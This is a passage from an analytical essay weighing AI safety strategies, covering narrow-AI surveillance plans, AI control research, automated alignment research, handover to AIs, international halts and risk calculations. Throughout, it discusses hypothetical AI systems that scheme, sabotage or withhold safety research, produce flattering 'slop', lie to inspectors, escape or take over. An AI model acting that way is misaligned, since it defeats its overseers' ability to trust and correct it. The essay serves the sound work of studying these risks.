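The follow-up adapts the plan to an AI that only produces formal proofs. The organization might make money in finance, nuclear energy or materials science, wherever experts could state a valuable problem precisely enough. In gathering intelligence, the "first and most obvious use" would be to attack widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The organization would seek an international ban on dangerous research instead of paying researchers to stop. It would win recognition as the body responsible for the ban and reward governments that helped enforce it. It might also restrict the most advanced chips to closely monitored cloud companies.

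A ban is more plausible than worldwide bribery, but it fits badly with the rest of the plan. An organization that began by breaking the world's encryption would have trouble becoming a globally trusted authority on AI, and governments that discovered the spying would probably treat it as an attack. The author also says they gave the last part of the plan much less thought than the others.

### Surveillance by narrow AI

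Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested an "AI Nanny" that would watch over the world and prevent the creation of dangerous AI. The nanny would itself be superintelligent, so people would first have to solve the control problem it was meant to postpone. Around 2018, Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, proposed a version that would use only narrow AI.

In this plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most likely the United States or China, would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The service might use it to break codes, analyze huge amounts of data, or find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. The country would then take over the world, set up an "AI police" to find and stop unauthorized AI research, and either ban advanced AI or develop it slowly.

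Turchin prefers an advantage in information to one in weapons. A system that could win a nuclear war couldn't also watch laboratories, but one that already knew everyone's secrets could become the police with few changes. A country with that advantage would also be more likely to know that it was ahead. In the Second World War, Alan Turing's code-breaking machines let the Allies read German messages, and Germany's failure to adopt harder codes suggested that it had nothing comparable.

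Turchin says that the plan could be dangerous and immoral, and presents it as what a "rational" power might do rather than as a recommendation. It amounts to starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage. A country that misjudged its lead could cause a world war, and one that succeeded could become a permanent and corrupt dictatorship. He expects any such advantage to last no more than a year. He would much prefer a committee under the United Nations to prevent global disasters, which would still need AI police, but he thinks countries are unlikely to set one up without some smaller scare first.

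The plan is a partial counterexample to the claim that nothing safe is strong enough. A program that searches phone records for signs of secret AI research might never scheme against anyone but could still help a government stop its rivals. Most of the danger would then come from the people who controlled the program, since making an AI narrow doesn't limit their ambitions.

Two of Turchin's assumptions also look less plausible now. He wrote that general AI lagged behind narrow AI, but the systems that proved major theorems in 2026 were general language models. He also expected secret services to stay ahead of companies. In December 2026, the NSA urged government agencies and businesses to move to stronger encryption at once. AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in existing systems before the warning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Parekh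 (2026) in *AI*. The agency may have known more than it said, but companies had clearly made discoveries that the government took seriously.

### A partial test in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was the defender's example in Yudkowsky's dialogue, so its proof lets people ask the critic's question about a real case. The comparison is limited, because the system wasn't in a box and nobody was using it to buy time. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, when a staff member asked Claude to try the problem. The attempt failed, but an unreleased version of Claude improved a longstanding result about how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function obey the hypothesis. As the title suggests, the company wanted to learn what the model could do. The later proof came from months of collaboration between Alpöge and Claude, and Alpöge supplied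 some of the guiding ideas.

The checking closely matched what the defender had imagined. The proof is 17 million lines of code in the language Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no active code, in case the original files contained anything malicious. The process took about a day.

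However, nobody destroyed the proof afterward, which makes it much more valuable. Mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true, and had written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow from it. To someone already 99% sure, a checker's 1 carries only about 0.014 bits of information (log₂(1/0.99)). Mathematicians mostly hope to gain new ideas from the proof, and a one-bit prover would have destroyed those. They may still have to wait for those ideas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points out that the checks establish the result without explaining it, and that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

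The proof didn't buy time, because the theorem gives nobody a way to slow down a rival developer. The ability to prove it may speed AI up. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky said that the methods should carry over to anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't yet fit for weapons, though the same process might soon produce uranium that is. Williams thinks the methods could carry over this way, but also suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so an AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

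It wasn't an isolated result. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that on 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving an important open problem. The defender in the dialogue had hoped for roughly this kind of leap in mathematics. But nobody trying to align an AI had been waiting for a theorem about prime numbers or fluid flow. One researcher had remarked years earlier that no proposed solution to alignment was stuck on an unproven conjecture.

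The ability that produced the proofs could help alignment more than the theorems do. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) argues that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the wider world, and that this order is lucky for safety. Claude worked through about 175,000 Lean files without giving up or trying to steal someone else's solution. Snider thinks a similar system might persist long enough to explain billions of features inside a neural network.

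This is a reasonable hope, but Lean checked whether each of Claude's steps was valid, and nothing comparable can confirm that an explanation of a neural network is complete. Good behavior on a mathematics problem is also weak evidence of how a system would behave if it could gain something by cheating. A commenter on Snider's post objected that lasting alignment might be far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or might not exist. The same AI would also be excellent at helping people build stronger AI, so more proving power buys time only if people apply it to safety faster than others apply it to capability.

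The clearest new hazards are in cryptography, the use the 2022 author named first. In 2026, AI also refuted standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers, and encryption depends on other assumptions of that kind. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic released four papers on 30 November with results found by an internal version of Claude. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist quantum computers. Such an attack would take far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three papers support the security of such systems.

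Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi (2026), says in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that separate, unpublished discoveries at both OpenAI and Anthropic, not those papers, prompted the NSA's advice. He thinks it is wrong to say that AI has "cracked" encryption, and government agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Still, correct mathematics had given defenders urgent work, because governments had been planning to replace older encryption by dates as late as 2035, and someone who records secret messages today may be able to read them years from now.

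A one-bit prover would be useful here. People could ask it to prove that some program below a given size breaks a particular code. If it returned a 1, they would know to replace the code, and the fire would destroy the method of attack along with the proof. Attackers who heard about the result would learn that an attack existed, but they would still have to find it. This would help protect banks, hospitals and governments, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI.

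## Whether the strategy is worth developing

Restricted AI could do some good and still be a poor use of researchers, money and computing power that could go into something else. People who worry about catastrophe disagree about what would be better.

Those who favor a stopgap want to get through a dangerous period with AI systems that nobody yet knows how to trust. Many of them now work on AI control, in which a laboratory sets up restrictions and monitoring meant to hold even if its own AI is working against it. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents, doesn't claim that control is a complete plan, but he thinks that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is "quite robustly good for reducing AI risk". He has seen no convincing reason to give this work less than about 20% of all safety research effort.

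Others would use AI mainly to speed up alignment research. The AI's answers would then need to bring a fundamental solution closer, but they wouldn't have to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025).

A third group would work on the fundamental problem first. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that most of the danger comes from superintelligence, and that methods for restraining weaker systems mostly don't address that danger. Shlegeris gave the 20% figure in his reply to this essay.

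The remaining option is to halt dangerous development by international agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for MIRI's technical governance team in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call a halt "the most credible path to avoiding human extinction". Aguirre would also keep developers from building superintelligence and have them build tools instead.

### False assurance

Wentworth simplifies the future to two stages. People first build AI of roughly human ability, which can speed up research dramatically, and later build superintelligence. He doubts that the early AI will kill everyone. It matters because people hope to use it to work out how to align a superintelligence, and he thinks the most likely disaster goes like this:

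1. A laboratory's alignment team asks its AI how to align a superintelligence.
2. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem.
3. The team can't tell, because its experience is all with weaker systems and nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the answer.
4. The laboratory adopts the plan and lets the AI improve itself. By the time anyone notices the mistake, it's too late.

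Nobody in this story schemes, so perfect containment and a perfect lie detector would make no difference. In one variation, a researcher examines the AI with various tools and concludes, perhaps correctly, that it isn't scheming, but an honest AI can still be wrong about alignment. In another, the AI has learned to please people and invents ingenious arguments for the team's favorite ideas.

Wentworth says many researchers put the risk of doom at 2% to 20% because they think that's how likely an early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds the range sensible for that danger, but thinks most of the risk comes from other dangers.

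A forum reader compared the two stages using invented numbers. If the early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 99% chance, the chance of surviving both is 0.9% (0.9 × 0.01). Spending a billion dollars on control might reduce the first risk to 5%, which would raise the chance of survival to 0.95%. If spending the same amount on alignment reduced the second risk to 98%, the chance of survival would rise to 1.8%. The increase from alignment is 18 times as large, but the reader concluded that both were worth billions.

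The comparison depends heavily on how dangerous superintelligence is. If each stage had a 10% risk, halving either risk would help equally. The comparison also assumes that money can buy progress on alignment. With the reader's figures, control would be the better investment only if a billion dollars spent on alignment reduced the risk from superintelligence by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks alignment researchers have no idea how to make progress might believe that.

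Shlegeris accepted the essay as a reasonable account of what control can't do, but he still thought scheming by early AI was a major danger. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement, over how likely such scheming is and how hard it would be to fix, but hadn't debated it in depth. Wentworth makes a good case that control isn't enough, but this doesn't show that a laboratory can do without it. A scheming AI could also hand over worthless research, and would be trying to get it past the reviewers.

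Bowkis and colleagues describe how false assurance could build up under a plan in which people use each generation of AI to study whether the next is safe. If researchers accept a mistaken safety assessment, they go ahead with confidence, whereas knowing they had failed to find a solution would at least give them a reason to stop. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right when all the earlier ones were, the chance of no mistakes after eight generations is about 66% (0.95⁸).

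Bad help can therefore be worse than no help, because people who wrongly think they have a solution probably won't wait, as they might if they knew they had none.

### Handing alignment research to AI

Carlsmith compares two ways to reach an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and then use it to finish the research. He argues that if people could succeed alone, they must also be able to succeed using AI, since anyone who can align a superintelligence can presumably align a weaker AI, which could then help with the rest. Using AI might also work where people alone would fail, and it would probably be faster.

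This is a good argument that researchers would be able to use AI, but they could still be more likely to fail with it than without it. Researchers working without AI might run out of time, while those using it might have enough time but trust a wrong answer.

Carlsmith responds by proposing to start with the research people can check best, by experiment or formal proof. He would have AI do a huge amount of experimental work, including on how to detect scheming and how training carries over to new tasks. People could then use the results to decide how far to trust AI on the more philosophical parts of alignment.

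The experiments help only if they reveal something about tasks that people can't check. An AI that is reliable on a thousand checkable questions may still be unreliable on an important one that can't be checked. Carlsmith replies that people often make confident predictions about situations they haven't tested. For example, he can be quite sure that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher knife, even though he has never tried it. But he has a lifetime of experience with other people, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

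The plan also makes it harder to keep the AI narrow, because alignment research may involve human psychology, game theory and computer security. Carlsmith agrees that narrower science would be safer, but he thinks the extra risk is worth taking, partly because leading models' training data already covers these subjects.

A scheming AI might also withhold its best ideas, and no amount of checking its work would recover them. Carlsmith says the idea of getting safe alignment research from such a system "should scare us". He would first look for another plan, such as holding back more capable AI. If people used the system anyway, he would want them to limit it to work they could check thoroughly, and to use that work to get rid of the scheming as soon as possible.

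At some point, people would have to decide whether to stop supervising the AIs. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, considers a handover in which AIs do virtually all the work of designing their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt would hand over to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed, since he expects more capable ones to be harder to align. He guesses that, with a good start, these AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of about a month over competitors.

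Much of the difficulty is getting that good start. If people had only a 50% chance of it, and a bad start always led to disaster, the overall chance of success would be about 45%. Greenblatt says that a rushed handover poses huge risks and that more time would be much better. Restrictions also stop protecting people once the handover is complete, so under this plan they are useful mainly beforehand, while people find out whether the AI deserves their trust.

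*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a rough draft of a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company would use supervised AI for safety research and stop making its systems more capable once they could, if properly aligned, take over the work. It would spend most of its lead making those systems trustworthy, then hand the work over to them. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". They recommend it only for a company with very limited time, and they expect real companies to do something less reasonable.

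*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover under different levels of effort, from 7% for Plan A, which has the most political support, to 75% for Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are one forecaster's judgments, but the range suggests that Greenblatt thinks people can still greatly reduce the risk. He nevertheless recommended working mainly on two less favorable cases, one where a responsible company has a modest lead and one where a small safety team inside a company has limited computing power.

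### Speeding up the race

Methods for getting useful research out of AI would also help people build stronger AI. A reader raised this objection with Shlegeris, asking why such methods would speed up alignment more than superintelligence. They might well speed up superintelligence more. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can usually measure directly whether an AI has become more capable, but have only indirect evidence of whether it's aligned. AI trained on measurable results is therefore likely to be better at capability research than at alignment research.

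It matters whether AI speeds up alignment research more than progress toward superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment would take ten years and superintelligence six. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes five years and superintelligence three, so alignment comes two years too late instead of four. If AI doubles only the speed of alignment research, alignment takes five years and comes a year before superintelligence.

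Shlegeris answered that the same objection would apply to almost anything that gives developers more options. The reader replied that it applies to most plans that never include a pause. Another participant suggested that a scheming AI would be more likely to sabotage safety research than capability research, so control would mostly help safety. The reader wasn't convinced, because a future superintelligence might be as dangerous to the scheming AI as to people.

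Control could also remove a reason to slow down. If early AIs schemed so openly that companies couldn't use them, the companies would have to deal with the problem before going further. Control would let them profit from AIs they still didn't trust.

Carlsmith argues that companies already spend so much on capability that safety researchers can add little to it. This is convincing for a small nonprofit, but less so for a leading laboratory whose methods its rivals will copy. He also considers the worry that using AI for safety will distract people from slowing AI down. He replies that this work deserves a substantial share of the effort and so isn't a distraction, but critics dispute how much it deserves.

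The size of the loss depends partly on who does the work. An engineer who builds secure sandboxes might not otherwise have made any progress on the theory of alignment, so little would be lost. The loss would be much greater if the field's best theorists spent five years designing monitoring systems for AI that will soon be obsolete.

The methods may also stop working when people need them most. Wentworth reports that control researchers often say their methods are for AI near human level and won't extend to superintelligence. Shlegeris thinks they would still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems, though he admits the phrase is vague. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap includes a limit beyond which control either fails or is too burdensome to be worth using. A stopgap with such a limit is useful only if developers stop when they reach it, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect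 companies to go past important thresholds too quickly.

### Why people may not be able to wait

Working on a fundamental solution first may take too long. Barnett and Scher think people might need decades of research before they could safely resume AI development after a halt. In the *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. If both are roughly right, even an excellent research program would finish far too late without some way to gain time.

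A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog makes a similar argument for partial measures. Its author thinks that understanding these systems deeply could easily take many years, and that competition and light regulation mean people can't count on waiting that long. The author still thinks people have a good chance of muddling through, partly because detecting misalignment in early systems seems manageable.

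Partial safeguards can stop most failures when combined. If three independent safeguards each stop half of all failures, only one failure in eight gets past all three. The benefit is smaller if the safeguards share a weakness.

Early systems also give researchers something to study. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one AI hide errors in a collection of research papers while people with AI assistants try to find them. They also suggest testing AI on completed research projects whose results it hasn't seen. These experiments wouldn't settle how a superintelligence will behave, but they could show that reviewers are much worse at catching errors than they think, before anything depends on their judgment.

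Automated research could be useful even if it never produces a solution. Carlsmith thinks it might produce evidence that alignment is too hard for the available methods, and so help persuade governments to hold back.

### Pressure inside the project

Stopping every rival might not give the winner much time either. A forum writer imagines a limited AI that permanently shuts down all competing projects and ensures that its operators can give their next, far more powerful AI whatever goal they choose. The operators still have to choose that goal, and the writer argues that pressure inside the project, which the writer calls internal time pressure, could force them to choose quickly.

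In one version of the story, the United Nations Security Council authorizes the limited AI, and voters around the world decide on the goal. All but one of the proposed goals would turn out well. The exception combines everyone's preferences using a formula with an unnoticed flaw. An AI that followed this goal would make people's lives much better while gently leading humanity to extinction over a few dozen generations, and nobody would object. If this proposal wins the vote before anyone finds the flaw, humanity dies out even though nobody else was racing to build AI.

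The story includes this pressure without explaining it, but possible sources are easy to imagine. Patients would want cures, partners might fear losing their influence, and staff might worry that somebody would seize control of the project. These pressures would probably vary a lot between projects, so the argument doesn't show that the time gained would always be short.

It does mean people shouldn't assume they can leave hard questions until they have stopped their rivals. The writer concludes that researchers should start studying now which goals would be safe to give a very powerful AI. The same pressure could affect an agreement to halt, because citizens of every country that signed it might want the benefits of more capable AI.

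### A halt, with or without new tools

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch" before they agree whether to use it. The switch would consist of the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor AI development and stop it on demand, including controls on specialized chips. Governments could then halt work on the most advanced AI until researchers had good reason to believe it could resume safely.

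They compare a halt with three alternatives. In a "US National Project", the American government would race to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide, much as a single group would in the more ambitious version of the restricted AI proposal. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under this project and under light regulation, medium if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and low under a halt. These ratings are their own judgments. They also acknowledge that a halt would be hard to set up, would delay the benefits of AI, and wouldn't be a complete strategy.

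A halt needn't take away the AI that people already use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Aguirre's approach leaves more room for new systems, since developers could keep improving a tool as long as it didn't combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. That would make it more attractive to industry but harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether somebody could turn a general tool into an autonomous agent.

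Under either policy, the agreement buys the time, so the tools don't have to be powerful enough to stop every rival.

The most common objection is that agreements may not last. The AI Futures team presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation rather than a prediction. They want the United States and China to slow AI down together, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they would also spread power across more companies and countries. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* that they decided against a full shutdown because they thought the agreement would become unstable. Instead, they would let AI keep improving slowly and pay citizens a share of the gains.

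In the comments there, someone writing for the team estimated about a 50% chance that even their own deal would collapse or become much weaker by 2040. If the deal began in 2029 and the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have a 28% chance of lasting twenty years. A complete halt might be less stable, because countries would give up more, or more stable, because violations would be easier to recognize.

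The same commenter estimated a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. The project would have only about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. That's a fairly low risk for such a long period, though the estimate comes from the team's own model of events that haven't happened yet.

Critics disagree about whether the deal is too strict or too lax. One reader thinks that people would lose control long before 2040 if they allowed millions of expert-level AIs to operate, however closely governments watched them. If that's right, it favors a full halt. Others doubt that China would sign a deal that kept it behind the United States, or that the United States would give up its lead. Mowshowitz agrees that this would be difficult, but points out that treaties often look impossible until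 countries sign them, and that governments quickly adopted lockdowns and huge cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic.

An agreement that eventually fails may still have bought useful time, but countries could build up chips in the meantime and then race even faster than before. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2040*, would deal with this. If the deal broke down, the signatories would destroy the computing equipment they had built since it began, for example with kill switches controlled by the rival country.

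Restricted AI could help such an agreement work. In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest placing AI inspectors in data centers and letting them report only one bit, whether the operator is complying, so that the operator wouldn't have to reveal its secrets to a foreign government. This is a much better use for a one-bit system than proving theorems, because governments would already have agreed to act on the answer. They would still need surprise visits by human inspectors, in case somebody had tampered with the AI or it was lying.

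### A break-even example

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers need ten years to find a fundamental solution, and that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe each year until they do. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all ten years is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

Now suppose people develop restricted AI. It reduces the yearly risk from other AI projects to 2%, but adds a yearly risk of its own, *r*. It also takes researchers away from the main problem, so the solution arrives in year twelve. The chance of survival is:

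*(1 − 0.02 − r)¹²*

If *r* is 1%, this is 69%, so restricted AI is worth developing. If *r* is 4%, it's 48%, and people would have done better without it. The break-even point is where the two chances are equal:

*r = 0.98 − 0.95^(10/12) ≈ 2.2%*

The break-even point changes a great deal with the other assumptions:

| Yearly risk from other projects | Year the solution arrives | Break-even added risk per year |
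|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 4.2% |
| 2% | 12 | 2.2% |
| 2% | 15 | 1.4% |
| 4% | 12 | 0.2% |

Supporters of a stopgap expect *r* to be small and the reduction in outside risk to be large. Yudkowsky would dispute that the reduction is large, since he doubts that a safe system could do much to stop other developers. If restricted AI reduces the outside risk only to 4%, it has to be almost perfectly safe to be worth building.

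Carlsmith's hopes are mostly about when the solution arrives. If AI speeds up alignment research enough for the solution to arrive in year eight, people can accept nearly twice as much added risk as in the original example. Critics who worry about losing talent expect the solution to be delayed instead.

Wentworth's objection requires another input, the chance that the solution is wrong. Suppose *r* is 1%, and people working without restricted AI would always recognize a false solution. If people working with it have more than about a 14% chance of accepting a false one, the advantage disappears, because 69% × 0.86 is about 60%.

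Supporters of a halt would object that the example compares restricted AI with doing nothing about other projects. Suppose an agreement reduces the total risk to 1% a year, but research under it takes twenty years. The chance of survival is 82% (0.99²⁰), better than any of the results above. If the agreement collapses after ten years and the risk returns to 5% a year, the chance falls to 54%, which is worse than if there had been no agreement and the research had taken ten years.

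All these calculations keep the yearly risk constant while a policy lasts, which is probably their least realistic assumption. Rival systems are likely to become more dangerous, and restrictions may become less reliable as the AI inside them improves. An added risk that is 1% in the first year could be far above the break-even point by the tenth, so the developers would also need to know when to stop using the system.
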